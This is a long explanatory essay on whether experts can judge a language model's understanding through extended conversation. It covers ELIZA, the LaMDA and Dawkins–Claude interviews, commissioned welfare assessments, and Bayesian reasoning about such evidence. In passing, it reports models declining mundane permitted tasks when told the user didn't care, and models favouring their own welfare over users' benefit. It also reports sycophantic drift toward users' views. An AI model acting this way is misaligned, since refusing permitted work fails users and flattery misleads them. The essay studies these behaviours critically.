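# Can domain experts reliably judge a language model's understanding in long, open-ended conversation?

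## What judging understanding through conversation involves

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce text of its own. Most people use one as a chat model, which replies to whatever they type. Specialists often judge these models as they would a new colleague, by talking with them about their field. For example, a hydrologist might spend two hours asking a model about coastal groundwater, with no fixed questions and no answer key. The model explains why wells near the sea turn salty, responds to a passing remark about limestone and adds a sensible caveat about pumping rates. The hydrologist concludes that the model understands the subject.

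The hydrologist's verdict that the model understands groundwater is sound only if four conditions hold. "Understands" must mean something that a conversation can reveal. What impressed the hydrologist must have come from the model, not from the hydrologist's own questions. Other hydrologists ought to reach the same verdict. Finally, a model that did not understand groundwater must be unlikely to produce two hours of conversation this good. The last condition matters most, and a pleasant conversation provides very little evidence that it holds.

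Even so, the hydrologist may well be right. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the strongest models of late 2026 are well past that. They prove results that mathematicians had left open and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A conversation can also make a model look worse than it is. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians with conventional resources. The doubt here is therefore about the method, because two hours of conversation with an expert might be a poor way to find out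 whether a model understands a subject, even if it does.

### Understanding as an ability

A workable and fairly modest sense of "understanding" is the ability to explain an idea, apply it to new cases, spot errors about it and stay consistent. Hydrologists have a textbook rule that for each metre fresh groundwater stands above sea level, it reaches roughly forty metres below, because fresh water is slightly lighter than salt water. Reciting the rule takes only memory. A model that understands it can explain why the densities give that ratio, and can work out that if pumping lowers the water table under a small island by half a metre, the salt water will in time rise by about twenty metres. It objects if the hydrologist wrongly says the salt water will also rise by half a metre, and it gives the same ratio an hour later.

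This sense of understanding has a basis in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes the philosopher Hills's account, which ties understanding why something is so to six abilities, including following another person's explanation, giving one in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion when the facts are similar but not the same. It also covers Wilkenfeld, who adds the ability to correct minor mistakes in one's own picture of a subject, and Kvanvig, who holds that someone can understand a subject despite false beliefs about minor points, but not about central ones. Understanding therefore involves several abilities and comes in degrees, which a verdict of "it understands" does not show. One mistake over a detail should not rule out understanding in a model any more than in a student.

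The definition does not concern consciousness. Lin similarly distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding of a human being. In Lin's view, current models have a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains but no experiential understanding. On whether models understand what they read and write, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided". One long-standing worry is that a system which defines symbols only by other symbols resembles a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A hydrologist can check whether the model is right about the island without settling this dispute.

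Feeling that one has understood something is also different from understanding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Hempel had warned earlier that a poor explanation can leave the questioner satisfied. Both were writing about people and science, but an expert who comes away feeling that the model "gets it" is relying on a similar feeling, about the model's understanding rather than their own.

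### Turing's test, and the objection that behaviour is not enough

The idea of testing a machine by talking with it goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing pointed out that a version without the human competitor is already used in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The author replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author answers that the phrase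 means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question builds on the last answer, so a candidate who relies on prepared answers soon runs out of them. Turing thought such a test could be used without first solving the mysteries of consciousness.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, denied that passing a conversational test would show understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. He follows the rules so well that his written answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He also answers questions in English, which he does understand, and readers outside the room find both sets of answers equally good. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle responded that the man could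 memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still understand no Chinese.

A year later Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. After each line the interrogator types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block gave it "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness belongs to the people who wrote the conversations. He compared it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only relays each one's moves to the other. Block accepted that the machine might need more strings than there are particles in the universe, but his argument required only that it be logically possible. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that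 the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

Understanding in the working sense can be tested however this argument is resolved, because explaining, applying, catching errors and staying consistent are all things a system either does or fails to do. Searle and Block dispute whether the right behaviour is sufficient for a mind or for intelligence, but neither denies that one can check whether the behaviour occurs.

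Block's worry still matters in practice. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses his machine in the debate about current models as the extreme case of a system that only retrieves stored answers. If a model did work like that, its good answers to familiar questions would not help an expert predict how it would answer unfamiliar ones. Lin thinks most model output recombines learned patterns, and that verbatim copying is real but limited. An expert can check for retrieval on a particular topic by changing the question. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 example involving GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. It could pass a standard puzzle about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it holds chocolate. When the psychologist Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still said the person believed it held chocolate. Pi and colleagues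 later found that many such errors went away once the puzzle stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. The missing piece was often a fact about bags rather than a grasp of belief, so experts need to interpret failures as carefully as successes.

### How a chat model produces its replies

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from its operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the product has fetched. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

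The hydrologist's words therefore become part of the input to every later reply, including the technical vocabulary, the choice of what to ask next, and remarks like "surely the limestone matters here". By the second hour that input may include thousands of words from the specialist, and a reply that looks like insight may elaborate on something the specialist supplied forty minutes earlier. Researchers use the term "cueing" for when a questioner gives away the expected answer through wording, direction or reactions. A human student can pick up cues too, but a chat model receives the full transcript each time it replies, up to the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The conversation does not change the model's underlying parameters, as Lin explains, so anything it appears to learn over two hours is in the transcript. A new chat starts without that transcript,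 unless the product keeps notes.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) shows how much the text given to a model can change people's impression of it. Interrogators chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a laid-back, slangy 19-year-old, but only 36% of the time when it had minimal instructions. The interrogators were undergraduates and paid online participants, not specialists. An expert's questions don't assign the model a persona, but they are also part of the text it responds to.

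The software also usually samples from the probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer in one conversation and a weaker one in another. A single conversation is therefore only one sample of the answers the model could give.

After the first stage of training, developers ask human raters which outputs they prefer and adjust the model to produce more like them. Lin stresses that this changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter for politeness. The raters' approval therefore shapes both the content and tone of replies, and can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or defer to the user at the expense of accuracy. This is awkward for the hydrologist, who is judging by impression a system that its developers tuned partly on other people's impressions.

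### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

Suppose the hydrologist asks a colleague for a second opinion and the colleague agrees. How much weight that agreement deserves depends on the reliability and validity of their judgements, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how consistently repeated judgements, or different judges, give the same verdict, and validity is how well the verdict measures what it is meant to measure.

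The usual statistic for agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two hydrologists each read the same 100 transcripts. Both say "understands" for 70 and "does not" for 10, and they disagree on the other 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80% of the transcripts. But each says "understands" 80% of the time, so random verdicts at that rate would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the 80% agreement therefore comes from both judges saying "understands" so often.

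High agreement between judges, as measured by kappa, does not show that their verdicts are correct. Suppose two judges assess 100 transcripts, of which 50 sound confident and 50 sound hesitant, and half of each group come from systems that understand the material. If both judges unknowingly go by confidence, they will agree on every transcript, giving a kappa of 1, but be right about only 50, which is no better than chance. Adding a third judge with the same habit would make the panel look more authoritative without making it more accurate.

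Lay judges seem to rely on such cues, at least when the task is to spot the human. Jones and Bergen's earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), found that interrogators based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and socioemotional traits (27%). ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's sentences back into questions, passed as human in 22% of games. The best version of GPT-3.5 passed in 20%, though nobody would conclude that ELIZA understood more. In the 2025 experiment, interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Specialists who set out to probe a subject they know should do better, but how much better has to be measured and can't be inferred from their credentials. Block used ELIZA as an example of human gullibility,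 but he also warned that judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems machine-like to them.

### How much one impressive conversation proves

An impressive conversation is strong evidence of understanding only if a model without understanding would be unlikely to talk as well. Suppose a model that understands groundwater gives an impressive two-hour conversation 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't understand it gives one 60% of the time. An impressive conversation should then multiply the odds that the model understands groundwater by 90 / 60 = 1.5, which is called the likelihood ratio.

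If the hydrologist starts at even odds that the model understands, two hours of excellent conversation raise the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If 100 of 200 models understand, 90 of those impress the hydrologist, and so do 60 of the other 100. Models that understand therefore account for 90 of the 150 impressive conversations, or 60%.

The hydrologist would have learned more from a disappointing conversation. On the same figures, 10 of the models that understand would disappoint, as would 40 of those that don't, so the probability that the model understands would fall from 50% to 20%.

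The result depends almost entirely on the 60%, the share of models without understanding that would still impress the hydrologist. If that share were only 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 9 and the same transcript would raise the probability to 90%. Yet this is the figure an expert is least able to guess. A hydrologist knows roughly how competent colleagues sound, but has probably met few people who could talk fluently about the subject for two hours without understanding it, and so has had little practice at telling the difference. To estimate the figure, someone has to hold the same kind of conversation with a comparator, such as a weaker model already known to fail at the subject, and see how often it also impresses the expert.

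Repeating a weak test adds little evidence if a model without understanding can pass each time in the same way. If four conversations each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 5, and even odds would rise to 84%. Independence here means that, among models that do not understand, doing well in one conversation does not make doing well in the next more likely. This is unlikely to be true of four similar conversations. If the model got through the first because of its confident manner, a topic that textbooks cover thoroughly and the hydrologist's helpful questions, it will probably get through the second in the same way. If, after one good conversation, a model with understanding has a 95% chance of another and a model without it has a 90% chance, the second conversation has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and raises the probability of understanding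 from 60% to only 61%.

Extra hours within a single chat are even worse, because the earlier conversation is part of the model's input for later replies. If the model adopts a framing early on and the hydrologist approves of it, both the framing and the approval stay in that input for the rest of the chat.

Asking a different kind of question provides far more evidence than asking more questions of the same kind. Suppose the hydrologist opens a fresh chat and, without hinting at the answer, poses an unfamiliar case that 80% of models with understanding would get right, but only 20% of those without it, including those that talk fluently. A correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. Combined with the first conversation, it raises the odds that the model understands to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. This test might take ten minutes.

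## Case reports: experts' verdicts after long conversations

Experts can rarely say how often a system without understanding would still impress people. ELIZA, an early chat program, impressed people even though it could not explain an idea, apply it or catch a mistake about it.

### ELIZA and the psychiatrists

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he never intended it as a chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method by imagining a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", catches only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. ELIZA similarly searched each sentence for a keyword, used that keyword's rule to split the sentence, and fitted the pieces into a stock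 reply. When it found no keyword, it typed a remark with no content or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

ELIZA's most famous script, DOCTOR, played a psychotherapist. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) explains that Weizenbaum wanted a setting in which ignorance would not break the illusion of understanding. If a psychiatrist asks to hear about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. DOCTOR's users, in the role of patient, supplied all the content. A hydrologist who asked it why wells near the sea turn salty would have found within a minute that it didn't understand the question.

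The best-known reaction came from Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Her request shows that the exchange felt private to her, but not that she had carefully judged the program to understand her. Another early user, a company vice president, mistook a version of ELIZA for Daniel Bobrow of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. Bobrow recounted in *A Turing Test Passed* that the vice president had come in one Saturday to use the computer for a demonstration. The vice president wasn't testing anything, so he had no reason to ask a question that would have revealed he was talking to a program.

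Psychiatrists matter more here because they judge people through conversation as part of their job. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes a 1972 interview in which Weizenbaum called many of the psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop the program for clinical use. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who later tested a simulated patient called PARRY on other psychiatrists, was developing his own computer therapist. In *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966), as quoted by EMHIC Global, Colby, Watt and Gilbert predicted that a suitable computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

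The doctors' enthusiasm for ELIZA doesn't show that it had fooled them. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Colby argued that patients in state hospitals saw a therapist perhaps once a month if they were lucky, and that an artificial therapist would be an improvement whatever its drawbacks. A psychiatrist could accept this argument without believing that the program understood anything. Weizenbaum was also recalling the converts' enthusiasm with exasperation, so his account is a poor substitute for their own reasoned verdicts.

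The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the "ELIZA effect" as people's tendency to see much more understanding in a computer's words than is there. In 2022 he questioned a language model and was unimpressed.

### Three interviews with opposite conclusions

In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, the Salk Institute neuroscientist Sejnowski (2022) compared Hofstadter's interview with two others from the same year. He wanted to know why capable people were reaching such different conclusions about similar systems.

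Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, described a playground scene to the company's chat model LaMDA and asked what the children in it were thinking. He increasingly felt that he was talking to something intelligent. Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked OpenAI's GPT-3 nonsense questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, talked with LaMDA about its feelings and came to believe that it was a person. All three verdicts came from people judging their own conversations, and they concerned minds in general rather than a model's grasp of a specialist subject.

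Lemoine's interview is the easiest to examine because he described his method. *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) combines nine conversations that he and a collaborator held with LaMDA over two days in March 2022. They merged and cut the conversations and moved some exchanges around, and the result reads like a single conversation. They kept LaMDA's replies verbatim, except that they joined some together. They also marked the questions they had edited and linked to the raw transcripts. They admitted that LaMDA's personality could vary from one conversation to the next, which readers can't see in the merged version.

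The questions were a bigger problem than the editing. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA answered yes. Later he told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person.

Lemoine raised the right doubt when he asked how he could tell that LaMDA understood its own words, and whether he might only be projecting. LaMDA replied vaguely that two people can understand the same thing and still interpret it differently. Lemoine then suggested that unique interpretations might be a sign of understanding. LaMDA agreed, and he asked it about *Les Misérables* and a Zen koan. It sensibly read the koan as meaning that enlightenment, like a broken mirror, cannot be undone. But Lemoine had based his standard on a vague reply and got LaMDA to agree to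 it before judging LaMDA by it. LaMDA also wrote that it had never come across this koan, and the interview includes no check of that claim.

When Lemoine also pointed out that LaMDA had described experiences it couldn't have had, such as being in a classroom, it replied that it was trying to empathise. He then asked how he could tell that it really had the feelings it described, and it replied that its code contained variables that tracked emotions. Lemoine said that checking was not that easy, because nobody knew how to find feelings among the model's billions of weights. The conversation therefore did not settle whether LaMDA's reports were true.

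Sejnowski suggested that the models act as a mirror, reflecting each interviewer's own intelligence and beliefs. If so, an interview may reveal more about the interviewer than about the model. In the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), he said that when he talks to ChatGPT, it seems as though another neuroscientist is talking back. This is worrying for specialists, because a model that picks up a neuroscientist's vocabulary and assumptions will sound like a colleague regardless of how well it understands neurons.

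The three interviews are weak evidence for the mirror hypothesis, though. Hofstadter and Bender used a different model from the other two, and each interviewer asked different questions, so the disagreement could have come from the person, the model or the questions. Sejnowski's own experiment is stronger evidence because he used only one model. He told GPT-3 beforehand to reply "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, and it then gave that reply to a question about walking across the English Channel.

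That result counts against Hofstadter's verdict as well as Lemoine's. GPT-3 must have had some ability to tell sense from nonsense, or the instruction would not have helped. Hofstadter's questions made the model look worse than it was, much as Lemoine's made LaMDA look better. The result also shows the limits of the mirror idea, because an interviewer can shape which abilities a model displays without supplying them. A model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before can't be reflecting its questioner's knowledge of the proof.

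Sejnowski proposed a formal test of the hypothesis but did not run it. Many interviewers would question the same model, and other people would judge the transcripts. For now, much of the support comes from users comparing their experiences. For example, *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on more recent Anthropic models, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 came across very differently to different people, partly because of how they talked to it and partly because of what they expected.

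### Dawkins and Claude

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave the most widely discussed verdict of 2026. In *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) argued that language models now pass Turing's test, and that the longer, more rigorous and more searching the interrogation a machine passes, the more convinced we should be that it is conscious. His verdict concerned consciousness, which the working definition of understanding excludes. But he based it on how well Anthropic's model Claude seemed to understand him, and that judgment can be examined separately.

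Dawkins talked with Claude for nearly two days. He asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, Turing's own example, and got one in a couple of seconds. Claude then wrote more in the Scots of Robert Burns, in Gaelic, and in the styles of several English poets. When he asked what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. He also gave it the text of a novel he was writing. The Church Times quotes his report that Claude read the novel in a few seconds and then showed "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told Claude it must be conscious, even if it didn't know it.

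The novel is the best evidence in the essay. It was unfinished, so Claude could hardly have been repeating published reviews or study guides, and its author was the person best placed to notice a misreading. But an author is also the reader most likely to enjoy praise of the book, and Dawkins did not report giving the same text to another reader or a weaker model for comparison.

In a follow-up essay, *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), Dawkins described how he tested Claude for flattery, knowing that chat models tend to flatter. He asked in one fresh chat whether Claude would agree that Donald Trump was the worst president in American history, and in another whether it would agree that Trump was the best. The replies were very similar, each listing opinions on both sides without committing to one. The test was well designed because the two questions invited opposite answers and no earlier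 conversation could influence the replies. Claude did not simply agree with the questioner, at least on this question.

But Dawkins had formed his verdict in a much longer chat, which he named Claudia, and he didn't run the same check there. He told Claudia, and another long chat called Claudius, what the fresh chats had replied. Claudia called itself "embarrassed" by the replies, and in a later letter to Claudius it rejected their caution as "the Cabinet minister's hedge". Dawkins had earlier compared Claude's reluctance to give opinions with that of a cabinet minister who has to toe the party line. So when Claudia seems frank, it might be repeating Dawkins's own view in his own metaphor. According to his footnotes, other phrases in the letters also came from him, including "mothership" for the model's training and a "debugging suit" for careful fact-checking.

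An automated reminder about drift in long conversations appeared below a letter. In both chats, Claude replied that a model that had drifted would also believe it was still on course. The reply was thoughtful but didn't show whether either chat had drifted. Dawkins wasn't sure what the reminder was about, and wondered in a footnote whether the mothership was "getting bossy".

He was candid about Claude's mistakes. Claude had him run a series of tests on a broken hearing aid, none of which worked, and a human specialist then solved the problem at once. It also kept wishing him good night in the morning. These errors concern small matters and don't show that Claude misread his novel.

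Dawkins had long been puzzled by the carbon cycle, and he reported that Claudius explained it very clearly. In the letters, Claudius teaches him that a cycle with "vast permanent reservoirs" is really two processes on incompatible timescales, not a true cycle. Earth scientists do distinguish a fast carbon cycle from a slow one, but the carbon in rocks is not stored permanently. Volcanoes return some of it to the air over millions of years, which makes the slow process a cycle. The letter is only a summary, and the original explanation may have been more careful. Still, a geochemist would probably have questioned the word "permanent", while Dawkins, a biologist pleased to have an old puzzle solved, had little reason to.

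Critics attacked both the method and the conclusion. Defector's *The Claude Delusion* argued that the interrogation was neither prolonged nor searching by Dawkins's own standard, since philosophers spend years on doctoral dissertations about consciousness. Mishra (2026), an admirer of Dawkins, argued in *This View of Life* that the ways of thinking he had learnt from Dawkins showed where Dawkins had gone wrong. Gleick (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, called the question about what it is like to be Claude leading and attributed the whole episode to the ELIZA effect. Gleick also supposed that Claude's response to the novel must have been fulsome. That is plausible, but without the response itself, neither Gleick nor Dawkins can show whether it was flattery or insight.

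The philosophers Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss were more sympathetic, pointing out in ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) that Dawkins had not claimed to be certain. They objected that the impression of a conscious mind comes from a persona that developers add to the language model, and that developers could equally have had the model play a squirrel. This is a good reason to distrust what a chatbot says about its feelings. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a verdict on understanding, because a model playing a squirrel could still correctly describe the groundwater under a small island.

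### Two commissioned assessments

Developers now pay for verdicts of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and safety, includes two outside assessments based on long interviews. Both concern the model's character and welfare, not its knowledge of a subject, but like the hydrologist, the specialists held the conversations themselves and then gave a verdict.

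The first assessor, a psychiatrist, spent about 20 hours with an early snapshot, a version of the model saved partway through training. The psychiatrist held half-hour sessions three or four times a week and grouped them into blocks of four to six hours. Each block ran in a single context window, so the model's input included all the earlier sessions in that block. The 20 hours therefore made up about three to five separate conversations.

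The psychiatrist took a psychodynamic approach, encouraging the model to voice whatever came up and looking for hidden conflicts in what it said. The psychiatrist concluded that the model's core concerns were aloneness, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. According to the assessment, the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" and excellent reality testing, showed no psychosis, controlled its emotions better as the sessions went on, and was "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word".

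This last observation weakens the others, because if the model adjusts to every word, some of what the psychiatrist found may be a response to the psychiatrist. The improvement over the sessions could mean that the therapy worked, or that the growing transcript helped the model infer what a psychiatrist hopes to see. Researchers have found that models agree more with their users over many turns, and we can't tell from a 20-hour case study without a control which explanation is right. The assessment also predicts that the model will function at a high level despite internal distress, which it will probably suppress. This is hard to test by talking to the model, since a calm conversation would fit the prediction as well as an anxious one.

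The psychiatrist then built a fixed test, which neither Lemoine nor Dawkins had done. It had 475 prompts, each answered in a single turn. Of these, 400 were designed to provoke one of eight psychological defences, such as denial or rationalisation, and 75 were controls. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies against a clinical rubric. It found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, 11% for Opus 4.1, and 4% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

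The drop from 15% is too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 4% is less certain. If the percentages refer to the 400 provoking prompts, the second drop is from about 16 responses to about 8, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten. The scoring model also came from the same family as the models it scored, so its criteria for a healthy answer might have matched theirs.

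Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, carried out the other assessment. Its researchers held 259 manual interviews with two intermediate snapshots and also ran automated tests. They found Mythos Preview much less suggestible than Opus 4 when discussing AI welfare. Its answer when asked whether it was conscious still depended partly on how hard the interviewer pressed. It usually said it was uncertain, but when pressed for a definite answer it usually gave a qualified "yes".

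Eleos also found that the model's reports about itself closely matched a section of the constitution Anthropic had written to describe Claude's nature. Anthropic would expect this, because it uses that document in training. Its researchers traced many of the model's statements of uncertainty about its experience to training material about Claude's character, using a method that estimates which material influenced an output. An interviewer who finds these statements subtle and honest may therefore be responding to what Anthropic's staff wrote.

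The most useful result came from the automated tests, in which Eleos compared the tasks Mythos Preview said it preferred with the tasks it chose. Its reports were largely consistent with one another, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. In the terms of the hydrologists' transcripts, the reports had some reliability and little validity. The model tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but then did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. An interviewer who asked about its preferences in ten different ways would have got consistent answers and might have mistaken that consistency for accuracy.

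### What the case reports leave out

Most of these verdicts lack a comparison. Dawkins did not discuss his novel with a weaker model, and Lemoine did not ask LaMDA to argue that it was not sentient. The Mythos Preview system card describes a test in which Anthropic asked several models to choose between an improvement to a model's own welfare and a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 chose welfare 47% of the time under neutral wording. That rose to 80% when the questioner claimed to be from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% when a note warned that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Someone who had used only one of these wordings would have formed a confident and quite misleading view. But the models ranked in the same order under every wording, so a comparison between models can be reliable even when the questioner's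 influence makes each separate result unreliable.

The interviewers weren't blinded either. The psychiatrist knew which model he was interviewing, and Lemoine had already made up his mind. A correction to the system card suggests that knowing a model's identity can shape how people read its words. One section collects staff impressions and anecdotes from testing Mythos Preview. A day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from that section because it had come from Opus 4.6. This was probably a clerical error, and it doesn't prove that staff couldn't tell the two models apart. But the quotation evidently read enough like Mythos Preview that nobody who checked the document caught the mistake before publication.

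The psychiatrist's 20 hours also produced only one clinician's opinion. Another psychiatrist might have found different core conflicts in the same transcripts, or none, and one opinion isn't enough to estimate how often two psychiatrists would agree. Hofstadter worked with Bender, and Lemoine with a collaborator, so neither pair provides two independent judgments.

The conversations also rarely produced answers that others could check. Readers can still assess Hofstadter and Bender's interview because it included a question about the Channel, and any adult knows that people can't walk across the sea. Eleos created a check by comparing the model's choices with its stated preferences, but no outsider can grade a response to an unpublished novel.

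Selective publication is the hardest gap for a reader to allow for. Berry and Ciston found several versions of ELIZA's most famous conversation in the archives, with edits by hand, and concluded that someone had tidied it up before publication. Lemoine cut his interview to a length that people might enjoy reading in one sitting. Anthropic chose staff excerpts that it openly described as striking, revealing or amusing. Hardly anyone writes an essay about a dull conversation with a chatbot. Suppose that a thousand specialists each hold a long conversation with a model, and 2% come away astonished. If only they write about it, the public will read 20 glowing reports, which could all be honest, about a model that left the other 980 specialists unmoved.

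### The case for open conversation

The method still has a good defence, because a fixed test can only measure what its author thought of in advance, and new models behave in ways nobody has anticipated. When Anthropic introduced the staff impressions, it argued that each model has its own character, and that formal evaluations often miss its subtler aspects. An expert in conversation can also notice something odd, ask about it, and ask again when the answer doesn't fit, as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet.

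In Eleos's interviews, Mythos Preview reported that it was reluctant to perform certain kinds of task. One snapshot named "corporate positivity-speak" unprompted, which would have been an odd category to include in a questionnaire written beforehand. The researchers then tested for this reluctance with an automated evaluation. The model wrote such text without protest when instructed. When told that the user didn't care whether the task got done, it declined many of these tasks, but did not do the same with other mundane work. The reluctance it had reported in open conversation therefore also appeared in its behaviour under controlled conditions.

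The psychiatrist's interviews also led to a test, but its result was less complete. In the interviews, the psychiatrist had identified intellectualisation, the use of excessive thinking to avoid uncomfortable feelings, as one of the model's main defences. The scoring model detected this defence more often than any other across the 475 prompts. However, the psychiatrist designed the test after the interviews, and it measured only defences, so it could not check the claims about aloneness or a compulsion to perform.

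Evidence from outside the conversation offers some support for the psychiatrist's claim that the model's distress is rooted in a fear of failure. Anthropic's researchers looked at activity inside Mythos Preview that corresponds to emotion concepts. They found that activity linked to desperation rose when the model repeatedly failed at a task, including one case in which it tried 847 times to use a broken tool. They had seen similar patterns in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the finding isn't unique to Mythos Preview. It also doesn't show that the model feels anything.

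Robert Long of Eleos defended interviews on similarly modest grounds, telling Luisa Rodriguez that models' reports about themselves are noisy and easy to manipulate, but still a good starting point for some purposes. Eleos is treating them that way. In *Dillon Plunkett*, a page on the site of the MATS research training programme, Eleos's chief scientist lists questions that fellows could study, including when and why a model's stated preferences differ from its choices, and how its reports about itself change as its persona drifts during a long conversation.

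## Experiments on fluency and confident tone

Dawkins, Lemoine and the psychiatrist all encountered a model's content and delivery together, so none of them could say which had persuaded them. Experimenters can separate the two by changing the delivery while keeping the content, or by removing the content while keeping a polished delivery. The most famous attempt used an actor, about half a century before ChatGPT.

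### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1970 a group of psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference heard an hour-long lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The organisers introduced the speaker, Dr Myron L. Fox, as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He was an actor who knew nothing about the subject. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who published the experiment in 1973, had based his script on a magazine article about game theory and coached him to fill it with double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes. He then took questions for half an hour, and nobody exposed him.

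In a questionnaire afterwards, everyone in the audience said that Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said that he had organised his material well, according to Significance's *PhDs couldn't tell an actor from a renowned scientist*. The experimenters also showed a film of the lecture to two other groups, who liked it too. The three groups were small, with 11, 11 and 33 people according to a forum discussion, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*.

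The half hour of questions makes this experiment more relevant to chat models than an ordinary lecture. The professionals in the audience could ask whatever they liked, and they were satisfied with the answers. However, they worked in mental health and education, and the mathematics that Dr Fox was supposed to know lay outside their field. The experiment suggests that educated people can question an impostor on an unfamiliar subject without finding him out, but it doesn't show that a game theorist would also have been fooled.

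The Dr Fox study also had no comparison lecture, and its questionnaire had no questions about whether the audience understood the talk or thought it was correct. It included questions about whether Dr Fox seemed interested in his subject and whether he presented his material in an interesting way. A listener could truthfully answer yes to both after hearing complete nonsense. Some of the written comments suggest confusion. One listener wrote that Dr Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together.

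Forty years later, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to several groups of students and again got high ratings. They also asked the students whether they had learnt anything, which the first experiment had not done. Most said no, and Peer and Babad concluded that the students had enjoyed the lecture without being fooled by it. That conclusion is a little too generous, because about 30% of the students did think they had learnt something, as Strømsø (2016) points out in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of the research.

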